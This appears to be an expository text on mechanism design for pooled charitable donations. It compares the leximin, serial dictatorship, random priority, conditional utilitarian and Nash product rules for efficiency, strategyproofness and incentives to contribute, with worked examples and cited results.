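The leximin rule gives one person's preference as much weight as a thousand identical ones. It is reasonable to ignore how many members are free in the evening in the club example, but ignoring numbers is not reasonable in most other settings, and Moulin (2024) calls this the rule's "fatal flaw" in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*. Two donors with the same list always have the same utility, so adding the second only repeats a number already in the ordered list of utilities, which cannot change how the rule ranks two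 distributions.

Under the leximin rule, a resident voting on a fixed budget can stay at home if someone who approves the same projects is voting, because her ballot would change nothing. This only discourages voting, but it becomes expensive when people contribute their own money.

Suppose two donors give 1 unit each, one approving only a and the other only b. The rule spends 1 unit on each project. A third donor, who approves only a, then adds 1 unit. The pool rises to 3 and the rule spends 1.5 on each project, so half of her unit goes to b. Her utility plus the money she keeps is 1.5 if she gives the whole unit, 1.75 if she gives half of it, and 2 if she gives nothing.

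The first two donors have a similar reason to give less. The size of a gift affects the outcome only by changing the size of the pool. If the first donor had cut her gift from 1 unit to 0.1 before the third arrived, the rule would have split the pool of 1.1 evenly. Project a would have received 0.45 less, and she would have kept an extra 0.9. The same is true for the donor who likes b, so each of them does best to give the smallest amount that counts as a contribution.

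An obvious fix is to weight donors by what they give. The rule would then maximise the lowest utility per unit contributed, uᵢ(δ)/Cᵢ, then the second lowest, and so on. If one donor gives 2 units and likes a, while another gives 1 and likes b, the weighted rule spends 2 on a and 1 on b, as it should. But in the example with three donors, everyone gave 1 unit, so the weights are equal, a still gets only 1.5, and the third donor gains no more from her gift than under the unweighted rule.

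Weighting also creates a new problem, because the result now depends on how many names the money is given under. If one donor gives 2 units, a gets 2, but if she splits her gift between two accounts, a gets 1.5. Two friends who both like a can therefore get more for it by giving under one name. The organiser could merge donors with identical lists, but any difference between the lists would prevent this. If the third donor also approves d, which nobody else likes and which would receive nothing, her list is unique and a gets 1.5 again.

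### Comparing one donor's utility with another's

It is at least clear what the rule equalises under approval preferences, because a donor's utility is then an amount of money, but with linear utilities the rule compares numbers that may mean different things for different people.

Suppose two donors give 1 unit each. Donor 1 values a at 1 per unit, donor 2 values b at 4 per unit, and neither cares about the other's project. The rule equalizes their utilities, which requires δ(a) = 4·δ(b), so it spends 1.6 on a and 0.4 on b. Donor 2's project gets a quarter as much money because she values each unit four times as highly.

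If we scale each donor's smallest positive value to 1, donor 2's value for b falls from 4 to 1, and each project gets 1 unit. But suppose donor 2 also values a third project, c, at 1. Her smallest positive value is then already 1, so scaling leaves her values for b and c at 4 and 1, and the rule goes back to spending 1.6 on a and 0.4 on b. It spends nothing on c, because donor 2 values b more and donor 1 values neither. Her favourite project, b, therefore gets 0.6 units less because she also reported a positive value for c.

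Does the lower number give donor 1 a claim to more money? If a and b were medical treatments and the numbers measured how well two patients responded, there would be a case for spending more on the patient who responds poorly. Leximin takes this case to its limit, since it would accept any loss to the other patient as long as he stayed better off. On the scale used here, though, a value of 4 only means that donor 2 likes b four times as much as her least-liked acceptable project, which does not tell us which donor is worse off. Someone who likes all her projects equally has no obvious claim to the money of someone with a clear favourite. (The Nash product rule avoids the issue, because multiplying all of one donor's values by the same number does not change its choice.)

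Approval ballots only reduce this difficulty. A donor who approves one project usually has lower utility than a donor who approves ten, so leximin tends to favour people with short lists. Whether they deserve this depends on why their lists are short. A club member who approves only one evening because they work on all the others has a better claim than a donor who could support many charities but refuses to consider them.

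### Hiding a popular project

A donor can exploit the rule's concern for the worst-off by pretending to be one of them. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, three donors truly approve {a,b}, {b} and {c}. If all three report honestly, the rule spends half the pool on b and half on c. It spends nothing on a, because b satisfies the first donor just as well and also satisfies the second. If the first donor reports only {a}, the ballots no longer overlap, and each project gets a third of the pool. Since she likes both a and b, her utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 of the pool, while the other two donors' utilities fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

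In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz and colleagues sampled approval ballots from several distributions and found that some voter could gain by lying under leximin in almost every case. In the worst cases, lying can multiply a voter's utility by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of projects.

However, a donor can gain from misreporting only by hiding projects she approves of. Brandt and colleagues note that she never gains by adding projects she doesn't like to her true list. The extra approvals make her look better off than she is, which lowers her priority under the rule.

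### Barring people from projects they claim to dislike

The first donor's lie works because she goes on enjoying b after claiming that it is worthless to her. If the organisers could keep her away from b, she would benefit only from a, and her utility would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Aziz and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let L be a donor's true list and L′ the list she reports, and let δ and δ′ be the leximin distributions for the honest and the false ballot. Then

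Σ δ(x), over the projects x in L, ≥ Σ δ′(x), over the projects x in both L and L′.

The right-hand side is what a donor who lies gets if she can use only the projects that she both likes and says she likes. This property is called excludable strategyproofness.

As with the conditional utilitarian rule, the proof treats dropped and added approvals separately. For dropped approvals, Bei and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose a donor shortened her list and, although barred from the dropped projects, ended up with more than she would have by reporting honestly. Start from the distribution that her lie produced and shift a little money toward the honest distribution. She loses slightly. But leximin ranks the honest distribution higher under her true list, so the shift must help someone who has less than she does, without hurting anyone at that person's level or below. The same holds under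 her shortened list, because her loss still occurs above that level. The shift would therefore improve the outcome by leximin's standard, which is impossible because the rule had already chosen the best distribution for the reported lists.

When a donor lies by adding approvals, Aziz and colleagues follow the rule's computation level by level. Every donor who was worse off than the liar keeps the same utility, and everyone else still gets at least the utility the liar would have had by being honest. If the lie raised her true utility above that level, the honest distribution could not have been optimal, because the rule could have given her more without pushing anyone else below her old level.

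If everyone is honest, exclusion harms no one, because it only keeps people away from things they don't want. But it can be hard to enforce. A club can turn away members who said they couldn't attend a session, and a cable company can block channels that a household claimed not to watch. Bei and colleagues also list sports facilities and shared computer memory as cases where exclusion is possible, and they point out that barring people from clean streets or a public park would be harder and more costly. Exclusion is usually impossible with charities, because a donor who secretly cares about a food bank benefits from knowing that it feeds people, and the organiser can't prevent that.

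The theorem also depends on how the rule measures utility. Some researchers divide each person's values by their total, so that everyone would have a utility of 1 if every project were fully funded. Bei and colleagues show that this version of leximin rewards lying even with exclusion. Suppose one donor approves a and another approves b, and each project gets half the pool. If the second donor falsely adds c, each of her two projects counts as only 1/2 per unit, and the rule has to spend two thirds of the pool on b and c to make her utility equal to the first donor's. If ties are broken in her favor, b gets the full two thirds instead of half. Exclusion doesn't prevent this, because she reported approving b and so isn't barred from it.

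### Truthfulness in related problems

In the problem that Bei and colleagues call cake sharing, a group can afford only part of a resource that all its members will use together. For example, a sports club might be able to rent a hall for half the day, and each member reports the times at which she wants to play. An hour in the hall can be booked only once, whereas a charity can absorb any amount of money. Members can also report any start and end times they like, which gives them many more ways to lie. Leximin remains truthful for any number of members, provided the club can keep members out of the hall at times they claim not to want. A generalisation of the rule remains truthful even if some hours cost more than others.

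If the club has n members and can open for a fraction α of the day, leximin guarantees each member at least α/(n − (n − 1)α) of the time she wants. For two members and half a day, that is one third. No truthful method can guarantee more if it depends only on how much the members' wishes overlap, not on which hours they want. A method that didn't have to be truthful could guarantee one half in the same example. If the club can't keep anyone out, no efficient and truthful method of this kind can guarantee each member any positive fraction of the time she wants, even with two members.

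Leximin does well in matching too. According to Shah's lecture slides *CSC304 L20*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2004 that a randomised leximin rule for pairing two groups of people is efficient, and that no coalition can gain by lying, if each person finds each partner either acceptable or unacceptable. Exclusion is built into this problem, since a person can't enjoy a partner she has rejected once that partner is matched to someone else. Moulin obtained a similar result for problems in which each person's share is a single number and she has an ideal amount. Using leximin to equalise people's gains over a starting allocation is then efficient, fair and safe from manipulation.

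For pooled donations, exclusion would still not fix the incentive to give. The third donor in the a, b and a example has told the truth, but half her money still goes to b. In 2024 Moulin left two questions open. The first is whether any efficient rule can be truthful under exclusion and also make every additional ballot count. The second is whether such a rule could guarantee a group of people with identical lists a share of the pool in proportion to its size.

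## Serial dictatorship and random priority

Under the leximin rule, a donor can gain by making herself look worse off than she is, because the rule compares her utility with everyone else's. Serial dictatorship instead has donors choose in an order fixed in advance, without comparing their utilities. The first donor picks the distributions of the whole pool that she likes best, the second picks her favourites among those, and so on.

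With approval preferences, the rule starts with the set of projects that the first donor approves, then takes the other donors in order. If a donor approves any project still in the set, the rule removes the ones she doesn't approve. If she approves none of them, the set stays the same. The projects left at the end all have the same supporters, so donors are indifferent to how the rule divides the money among them. With linear utilities, each donor in turn keeps the remaining projects that she values most.

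Students who choose dormitory rooms in a fixed order use a similar procedure, but the first student takes only one room, whereas the first donor decides how to spend everybody's money.

In the five-donor example, if donor 5 comes first, W gets all 5 units because it is the only project she approves, and the order of the other donors doesn't matter. If donor 3 comes first and donor 1 second, donor 3 narrows the choice to X and Y, and donor 1 picks Y. Y then gets all 5 units, including the 3 given by donors 2, 4 and 5, who don't approve it. With approval preferences, the rule always spends either the whole pool or none of it on projects a given donor approves.

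The rule is efficient. Suppose some other distribution were better for at least one donor and worse for none. The highest-ranked donor whose utility would change would be better off, and everyone above her would be as well off as before. That distribution was therefore still available when her turn came, and she would have picked it.

It is also strategyproof. A donor's report doesn't affect which options the higher-ranked donors leave her, and an honest report gets her the best of those options. This argument also works for linear utilities, whereas both utilitarian rules are strategyproof only with approval preferences.

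Serial dictatorship is a poor way to raise money. When donor 5 comes first, donor 3's unit raises W from 4 to 5 but leaves her own utility at 0. Giving 100 units wouldn't help her either, because her rank does not depend on her gift. Donor 5 could give one cent and still control the whole pool. Brandl and colleagues reject rules based on serial dictatorship because these rules do not combine efficiency with an incentive to contribute.

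### Why such an unfair rule is a serious candidate

With linear utilities, only dictatorships are both efficient and strategyproof. The economist Aanund Hylland proved this in 1980, in a paper he never published.

The theorem assumes at least three projects, fixed contributions and a single favourite project for each donor. The rule must work for every combination of linear utilities, and it may use the donors' exact values as well as their rankings of the projects. In the version in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005), the rule must be strategyproof and must spend the whole pool on any project that is everyone's favourite. The only rules that meet these conditions are random dictatorships, which assign each donor a share of the pool and spend it on her favourite project. The shares add up to 1 and do not depend on what anyone reports.

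Efficiency then requires one donor's share to be the whole pool. Suppose donor 1's share β is strictly between 0 and 1. Let her favourite project be a and everyone else's be b, each worth 1 per unit to those who like it and 0 to the others. Let everyone value a third project, c, at v per unit, slightly less than 1. The rule spends β of the pool on a and the rest on b, so donor 1's utility is β per unit of the pool and everyone else's is 1 − β. Spending everything on c would give every donor v, which is better for all of them if v is larger than both β and 1 − β. Since β is fixed before anyone reports, there are always preferences that make the rule inefficient.

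Dutta and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but all agree on the second-best option. A random dictatorship gives that option nothing. If each voter contributed 1 unit, her utility might be 1 for each unit spent on her favourite, 0.9 for each unit spent on the shared option and 0 for each unit spent on other people's favourites. Spending the whole pool on the shared option would then raise everyone's utility from 1 to 900.

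The theorem does not cover the case of two projects, where majority voting is efficient and strategyproof without making anyone a dictator. Approval preferences also fall outside the theorem, because a donor who approves several projects has no single favourite, so the utilitarian rule can be efficient and strategyproof there. Brandt and colleagues prove separately that efficiency and strategyproofness conflict again if every donor must also get a positive share. The theorem treats contributions as fixed, so it would allow a rule that makes the largest donor the dictator. Under that rule, a donor could gain a great deal by giving more than the current largest donor, but might gain nothing from a smaller gift.

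If donors may be indifferent between projects, a dictator can have several favourites. Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, showed that a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity then gives each person some chance of being a "weak dictator". The rule funds only the weak dictator's favourites, but may choose among them in some other way. Serial dictatorship leaves that choice to the next donor in the ranking.

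Dutta and colleagues offered a simpler proof of Hylland's result, but John Hegeman of Stanford found a mistake in it. Their erratum, *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2008), repairs half of the faulty step but needs an extra assumption for the other half. It is enough to assume that the rule never funds a project that everyone ranks last. Every efficient rule meets this condition, since moving the money from such a project to some donor's favourite would help her and hurt nobody.

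*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers a simpler ballot, on which donors only rank the projects. It studies rules that turn rankings into probabilities, which can also represent shares of a budget. It shows that a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships if it has to avoid projects that are worse for everyone than some other project. If the mixture itself must also be efficient, one person must dictate.

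Weakening the honesty requirement does not help much either. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) require only that honesty is each person's best choice on average if she expects the others to be honest. They find that an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most one half, and she gains by giving her favourite the highest possible score and her least-liked option the lowest. Dictatorship is again the only rule that meets both requirements. However, their efficiency test is stricter than Hylland's, because it compares average utilities over all the preferences people might have. Majority voting between two projects fails this test because it ignores how strongly people feel.

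### Averaging over all rankings

Serial dictatorship is unfair because it uses only one ranking. *Random priority* runs serial dictatorship once for every possible ranking and averages the results. Five donors can be ranked in 120 ways, but the average is easy to find by hand because each donor comes first in a fifth of the rankings. With a pool of 5, the rankings that put a given donor first therefore contribute 1 unit of spending to the average.

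When donor 1 comes first, only W and Y remain. Donor 4 approves neither, so the rule skips her. Whichever of donors 2, 3 and 5 comes next decides the outcome, and two of those three prefer W. Project W therefore wins in two thirds of these rankings and Y in one third. The same reasoning for the other donors gives the rest of the table.

| Donor ranked first | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
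| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7/3 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Donors 1 and 2 now have utility 3.17, donors 3 and 4 have 1.83, and donor 5 has 2.33, so everyone gets more than she gave. The distribution is decomposable because each row of the table spends one donor's unit on projects she approves. Random priority is also strategyproof, because reporting honestly is best for a donor in every ranking and therefore on average.

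But the rule funds both Y and Z, which no efficient distribution does. Moving Y's money to W and Z's money to X would raise donor 5's utility by 5/6 of a unit without lowering anyone else's.

Random priority can leave everyone worse off than another split of the budget would. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) give an example in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, in which four people rank four options, with some ties. Random priority divides a budget of 12 into 5, 5, 1 and 1, but all four people would be better off if the first two options got 6 each, however strongly they prefer some options to others. The paper also proves that when rankings can include ties and there are at least four people and four options, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while treating all people alike, treating all options alike and matching random dictatorship whenever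 everyone has a single favourite. This holds even if strategyproofness only rules out lies that would benefit the liar under every utility function consistent with their ranking.

Random priority also needs an adjustment when donors choose how much to give. In the plain average, donor 3 gets 11/30 of the pool whatever the size of her gift. If she gave 0.1 instead of 1, she would keep 0.9 and lose 0.33 in utility. The rule can instead put each donor first in proportion to her contribution and rank the others at random behind her. An extra unit from donor 3 then goes entirely to projects she approves, and the other donors' money is spent as before.

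### Random priority against the conditional utilitarian rule

Random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule both spend each donor's money on projects from her own list. The conditional rule picks the ones with the most supporters, while random priority lets the other donors choose among them in random order. Aziz and colleagues show that, with approval preferences, total utility is therefore never higher under random priority than under the conditional rule. In the five-donor example, it is 12.33 under random priority and 13 under the conditional rule.

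Sometimes every donor does better under the conditional rule than under random priority. Suppose six donors give 1 unit each. Donors 1, 2 and 3 approve a, and donors 4, 5 and 6 approve b. Three smaller projects each have two supporters, one from each group: donors 1 and 4, donors 2 and 5, and donors 3 and 6. The conditional rule spends 3 units on a and 3 on b, which gives everyone utility 3. Random priority spends 2 units on a, 2 on b and 2/3 on each of the smaller projects, which gives everyone 2.67. Random priority can never be better for every donor, because its total utility is never higher than the conditional rule's.

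The conditional rule is also efficient whenever random priority is. Random priority funds every project whose supporters do not all approve some more widely supported project, because such a project wins when its supporters are at the top of the ranking. The conditional rule funds only projects of this kind, and often not all of them. Whether a distribution is efficient depends only on which projects get money, not on how much each gets. If funding all of random priority's projects is efficient, funding only some of them is too.

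The exact result of random priority is also hard to compute, whereas the conditional rule only needs a count of approvals. With 20 donors there are more than two billion billion rankings, and no known shortcut works in general. Aziz and colleagues did not run random priority for 15 or 20 donors in their simulations because it was too slow. Averaging the results of a million randomly drawn rankings would estimate each project's share to about a tenth of a percentage point, but donors would then have to trust that the rankings were drawn fairly.

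Moulin ranks the conditional rule first. With approval preferences this seems right, although some donors do better under random priority. In the five-donor example, donors 3 and 4 get 1.83 each under random priority and only 1.5 under the conditional rule, because random priority sends some of donor 1's and donor 2's money to Y and Z. The case for the conditional rule is weaker with linear utilities, because it is no longer strategyproof, while random priority still is.

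### Dictating over one's own contribution

Another solution is to keep a single ranking of donors but apply it to each contribution separately. Each donor chooses first how her own money is spent. If she likes several projects equally, the other donors choose among them in the order of the ranking.

With the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, donor 1's unit can go to W or Y, and donor 2 breaks the tie in favour of W. Donor 1 sends donor 2's unit to W and donor 3's unit to Y. Donor 4's unit can go to X or Z. Donor 1 has no preference between them, so donor 2 decides and picks Z. Donor 5's unit goes to W. In total, W receives 3, Y receives 1 and Z receives 1.

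The conditional utilitarian rule gives the same distribution if it breaks ties in favour of Y and Z. This distribution is decomposable but wasteful, because spending 4 on W and 1 on X would be better for donor 5 and no worse for anyone else. With the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, serial dictatorship would have avoided the waste by spending 3 on W and 2 on X. However, the organisers have to fix the ranking before they see the ballots, and that ranking could also be wasteful if the same five ballots came from different donors. When contributions are equal, averaging serial dictatorship over all rankings gives random priority.

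Donors have no reason to withhold contributions. An extra unit from a donor goes to projects she likes, without changing how anyone else's money is spent. When she first joins, the rule also takes her preferences into account when breaking ties over other people's contributions, which can only help her.

Donors still cannot gain by lying when utilities are linear. Under the conditional rule, a donor who valued a at 3 and b at 1 could raise her utility from 4 to 6 by hiding her approval of b, which three others were funding. If she dictates over her own unit, she spends it on a and gets utility 6 without lying.

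Both repairs provide fairness and an incentive to contribute, but by Hylland's theorem they must sometimes be inefficient, because both remain strategyproof with linear utilities and neither makes anyone a dictator over the whole pool. Suppose two donors give 1 unit each. Per unit spent, each donor gets 1.2 from her own pet project, 1 from a shared compromise and nothing from the other's pet project. Both repairs fund the two pet projects, so each donor gets 1.2, but each would get 2 if both units went to the compromise. Brandl and colleagues compare this kind of case to a prisoner's dilemma, because each donor does better by funding her pet project whatever the other does.

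## The Nash product rule: efficient and rewarding to contributors

In the example of the two pet projects, the Nash product rule spends the whole pool on the compromise and still gives both donors a reason to contribute. If one donor stays out, her utility is 0, because the rule spends the one unit contributed on the other donor's pet project. Joining raises her utility to 2.

The Nash product rule is the obvious benchmark for the others because Brandl and colleagues know of no other rule that is both efficient and contribution incentive-compatible for any number of projects. The utilitarian, leximin and serial dictatorship rules are efficient, but a donor may gain little or nothing by contributing under them. The conditional utilitarian rule rewards every contribution but can be inefficient.

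### Multiplying utilities

The rule chooses the distribution δ that maximises

∏ uᵢ(δ)^Cᵢ, multiplied over the donors.

Each donor's utility is raised to the power of her contribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and does not change which distribution comes out on top, so the rule also maximises

Σ Cᵢ·log uᵢ(δ), summed over the donors.

The Nash product rule goes back to John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. It compares utilities on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. Like leximin, it gives more weight to donors with low utility, but a large enough gain for others can still outweigh a loss to the worst-off donor. Every contributor gets some utility, because a single utility of zero would make the product zero.

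The rule is efficient because it chooses a distribution with the largest possible sum of logarithms, and any distribution that was better for one donor and worse for none would have a larger sum. Several distributions can tie for the maximum, as they do in the five-donor example when donor 5 stays out, but each donor's utility is the same in all of them.

The exponents must be proportional to the contributions. Suppose one donor gives 2 units and approves only project a, while another gives 1 unit and approves only project b. With exponents w₁ and w₂, the rule divides the pool between a and b in the ratio w₁ to w₂. Decomposability requires 2 units for a and 1 for b, so w₁ must be twice w₂. Equal exponents would give each project 1.5 units, so half a unit of the first donor's money would go to b.

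Weighting by contributions also means that a donor cannot change the outcome by splitting her donation between accounts. If she gives 3 units under one name, her factor in the product is u³. If she gives 2 units under one name and 1 under another, it is u²·u = u³. Splitting can change the outcome under the conditional utilitarian rule, which counts each donor once regardless of how much she gives, and under the weighted version of leximin.

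The Nash product rule uses only the ratios between a donor's own values, so it doesn't require judging whether one person's 4 is worth more than another person's 1. Multiplying all of a donor's values by a constant k doesn't change the outcome, since it only adds Cᵢ·log k to every distribution's sum. For example, when one donor values a at 1 and the other values b at 4, leximin spends 1.6 units on a and 0.4 on b, while the Nash product rule spends 1 on each. The Nash split stays the same if the second donor also reports valuing a third project at 1.

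### The five donors again

In the five-donor example, the rule spends 3 units on W and 2 on X. Donors 1, 2 and 5 have utility 3, and donors 3 and 4 have utility 2. The product of the utilities is 3·3·2·2·3 = 108, compared with about 98 under leximin, 83 under the conditional utilitarian rule and 0 under the utilitarian rule.

To check that no other distribution does better, consider adding a little money to project x. The sum of logarithms then rises at the rate

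m(x) = Σ Cᵢ·uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ), summed over the donors.

With approval preferences and gifts of 1 unit, each supporter of x adds 1 divided by her current utility to m(x). If one project had a higher m(x) than another that is receiving money, moving a little money from the second to the first would raise the sum of log utilities. At the maximum, therefore, all funded projects have the same m(x), and no unfunded project has a higher one. Because the logarithm curves downward, any distribution that meets this condition is optimal.

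| Project | Spending | Terms from its supporters | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1/3 + 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Z | 0 | 1/3 + 1/2 | 5/6 |

Donor 3 gained nothing from her gift under the utilitarian rule, but she gains from it under the Nash product rule. If she doesn't give, the rule spends 8/3 on W and 4/3 on Z, and her utility is 0. If she gives her unit, X gets 2 and her utility is 2. Half of that comes from donor 4, who approves both X and Z and whose money moves from Z to X.

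The first part of her gift brings most of the gain. If she gives an amount c of at most half a unit, X receives c(4 + c)/(1 + c), which is 0.85 for a quarter of a unit and 1.5 for half a unit. At half a unit, Z receives nothing, and each further cent she gives adds exactly one cent to X.

### Where each donor's money goes

Both funded projects in the table have m(x) = 1, and this is no accident. Call the common value λ. Multiplying m(x) = λ by δ(x) and adding up over all projects gives λ·|C| on one side. On the other side, the terms for donor i add up to

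Cᵢ · Σ uᵢ(x)·δ(x) / uᵢ(δ) = Cᵢ,

because the sum over projects is just her utility. The total over all donors is |C|, so λ = 1.

Now assign to donor i the payments

δᵢ(x) = Cᵢ·uᵢ(x)·δ(x)/uᵢ(δ).

Her payments add up to Cᵢ, and she pays nothing to a project that is worthless to her. The payments to a funded project x add up to δ(x)·m(x), which equals δ(x). The distribution is therefore decomposable. Brandl and colleagues adapted this argument from a 2014 working paper by Guerdjikova and Nehring, who had proved the same property for approval preferences.

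The formula also determines how each donor's contribution is divided among the projects. A donor who gets half of her utility from a project pays half of her contribution to it. An online service could therefore publish only the overall distribution, without handling any money, and each donor could calculate her own payments from it without seeing anyone else's ballot.

With linear utilities, a donor's contribution can add less to her utility under the rule than if she spent it directly on her favourite project. Suppose two donors give 1 unit each. The first values only project a, at 1 per unit spent, and the second values a at 1 and b at 3. The rule spends 1.5 on a and 0.5 on b. The second donor gets a utility of 1.5 from each project, so she pays half a unit to each and her total utility is 3. If she had given nothing, the first donor's unit would have gone to a and she would have had a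 utility of 1, so her contribution adds 2. Spending it directly on b would have added 3, so the rule fails stronger contribution tests based on a donor's favourite project.

The terms in m(x) also work as personal prices. In the five-donor example, donors 1, 2 and 5 would each pay a third of the cost of an extra unit for W, which covers the cost exactly. For Y, donor 1 would pay a third and donor 3 a half, which leaves a sixth uncovered, so Y gets no money. At these prices, no donor could buy a distribution she prefers with the sum she contributed. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, and Fain, Goel and Munagala connected it to the Nash product in 2016.

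### A procedure that finds the outcome

Donors can approach the Nash outcome by repeatedly adjusting their payments. Start from any distribution that gives every project some money. In each round, every donor splits her contribution in proportion to the utility she got from each project in the previous round. The payments add up to a new distribution, in which project x receives

δ(x)·m(x).

Projects with m(x) above 1 grow and those below 1 shrink.

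The five-donor example starts with 1.25 units on each project. In the first round, donors 1 to 4 split their money evenly between their two projects and donor 5 gives everything to W, so W gets 2 units and the others get 1 each. Donor 1 now gets twice as much from W as from Y, so in the second round donor 1 gives 2/3 of a unit to W and 1/3 to Y. After ten rounds W has 2.82 units, X has 1.71, and Y and Z have 0.24 each. From then on, Y and Z lose about a sixth of their remaining money in every round.

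The procedure comes from finance, where Thomas Cover studied it in 1984 as a way to choose a portfolio, with stocks in place of projects and possible market outcomes in place of donors. Investors know the objective as the Kelly criterion. Brandl and colleagues give a short version of Cover's proof, which shows that the sum of logarithms rises in every round by at least an amount that depends on how far the distribution moved. Because the sum cannot rise forever, the moves shrink toward zero, and the sum approaches its maximum. If only one distribution is optimal, the procedure converges to it.

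Stopping early is safe. Every distribution after the starting one is decomposable, since donors never pay for projects they don't value. Cover also showed that if no project's m(x) exceeds 1.01, the weighted geometric mean of the donors' utilities is within about 1% of the best possible.

### Why every gift pays for itself

An efficient and decomposable rule could cancel out Felix's unit for project q by moving Dominik's money to p. The Nash product rule avoids this for the same donors, as Brandl and colleagues' talk shows. With Felix's unit, p and q get 3 each. Without it, Dominik pays 4/3 to p and 2/3 to q, and q gets 5/3. Felix's unit is therefore worth 4/3 to him, because when he joins, 1/3 of a unit of Dominik's money also moves from p to q.

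The general proof is much harder than the one for decomposability. Brandl and colleagues tried to differentiate the conditions on m(x) and got nowhere, and they credit the technique that worked to Fedor Nazarov. It tracks a donor's utility per unit of the pool, U = uᵢ/|C|, as her contribution grows. With approval preferences, U is the fraction of the pool spent on her projects. The key step is a lower bound on how fast U rises:

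dU/dCᵢ ≥ (1 − U)/|C|.

To get the bound, suppose she adds a tiny amount dC. Consider raising the spending on all her acceptable projects by a small fraction t and cutting the others in proportion. The old distribution was optimal for the old contributions, so this shift costs the old objective nothing to first order. The remaining loss is at most ½·t²·|C|·U/(1 − U). The extra gift, meanwhile, adds weight dC to the logarithm of her utility, which the shift raises by about t, for a gain of t·dC. With the best choice of t, the net gain is

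½·(dC)²·(1 − U)/(U·|C|).

The rule's actual response must produce a net gain at least as large as the expression above. When the gain from a change is proportional to its size and the loss is proportional to its size squared, the gain at the best size is twice the net gain. The gain here is her own term, dC·dU/U, so it must be at least twice that expression. Dividing by dC/U gives the bound on dU.

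Integrating from a contribution of zero up to Cᵢ then shows that |C|·(1 − U) never rises as she gives more. With approval preferences, this quantity is the money spent on projects she does not approve, so each unit she adds to the pool must raise spending on the projects she approves by at least a unit. For donor 3, the amount spent on projects she does not approve falls from 4 units to 3.

The bound is needed only while U is below 1. With linear utilities U can be higher, but it never falls as the donor gives more, so each unit added to the pool still raises her utility by at least 1. Comparing giving with not giving at all is also enough, because increasing a gift has the same effect as adding a new donor with the same preferences.

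### Protection for groups

The Nash outcome is in the core, meaning that no group of donors could take back its contributions and spend them so that at least one member gained and none lost. This assumes that members who leave get nothing from what the other donors fund. If a group could improve on the Nash outcome in this way, its members' ratios of new to old utility, weighted by their contributions, would add up to more than the group's total contribution. But each unit the group spends on a project x adds at most m(x) to that sum, and m(x) is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total contribution.

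Aziz and colleagues proved in *Fair mixing* that the Nash product rule also satisfies *average fair share*. When each donor gives 1 unit, this guarantee applies to any group of k donors who all approve some project x. If the group spent all its donations on x, each member would get utility k from them. Average fair share requires the members' average utility to be at least k. The Nash product rule satisfies it because the members' terms in m(x), each 1 divided by a member's utility, add up to at most 1. These k terms therefore average at most 1/k, so the members' utilities average at least k.

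In the five-donor example, only the Nash outcome meets this condition. W's three supporters need a total utility of at least 9, so 3W + Y + Z ≥ 9, where each letter stands for the spending on that project. X's two supporters need at least 4, so 2X + Y + Z ≥ 4. Because the pool is 5, adding the two inequalities gives W ≥ 3. At most 2 units remain for the other projects, and the second inequality holds only if X gets both. The conditional utilitarian rule fails because it gives X's supporters a total of only 3, though W's supporters get 10.

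The rule also treats separate communities independently. If some donors like only local projects and others only foreign ones, the sum of logarithms splits into two parts, and each group's money goes to its own projects exactly as it would if the other group did not exist. Aziz and colleagues show that the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority share this property, whereas under the utilitarian and leximin rules a change in one group's tastes can shift money between groups.

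### Evidence that the rule is special

Replacing the logarithm with another function g gives a family of alternative rules, each of which maximises Σ Cᵢ·g(uᵢ(δ)). The family includes the utilitarian rule weighted by gifts, where g(u) = u, and many rules that favour the worst-off more strongly than the Nash product does.

None of the alternatives protects groups. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved this in 2002, and in the model with contributions two donors are enough to see why. Let one give C₁ and approve only a, and the other give C₂ and approve only b. Decomposability requires the rule to spend exactly C₁ on a and C₂ on b. For that to be the maximum, an extra unit must be worth the same on either project, so

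C₁·g′(C₁) = C₂·g′(C₂).

This must hold for all gifts, so z·g′(z) must be constant, which means g is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

If the gifts are 2 and 1, the logarithm allocates 2 and 1 to the projects. The square root allocates 2.4 and 0.6, at the smaller donor's expense, and g(u) = −1/u allocates about 1.76 and 1.24, at the larger donor's expense. Many rules in this family satisfy strict participation, the test for fixed budgets, but according to Brandl and colleagues, only the Nash product rule is contribution incentive-compatible.

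Guerdjikova and Nehring arrived at the rule while looking for a way to weight experts. In their setting, each "donor" is a field of competence and "approves" the experts who have it. As Brandt and colleagues summarise the result, the Nash product rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. If two separate groups would divide their budgets in the same proportions, the merged group must do so too. A project gets nothing if another project has all its supporters and more, and deleting a project that gets nothing doesn't affect how the budget is divided. When every ballot names one project, each donor's contribution goes to the project they named. The list also includes two technical conditions, continuity and convexity.

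These results rely on more than efficiency and an incentive to give. In the 2022 published version of their paper, Brandl and colleagues call it plausible that those two properties alone single out the Nash product rule, but they could not prove it. Efficiency and decomposability are not enough to single it out, because another rule has both properties. Under that rule, each donor gives everything to her favourite among the projects that the Nash product rule funds. The result is still decomposable, and it is still efficient because no new project receives money.

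### Hiding a popular project

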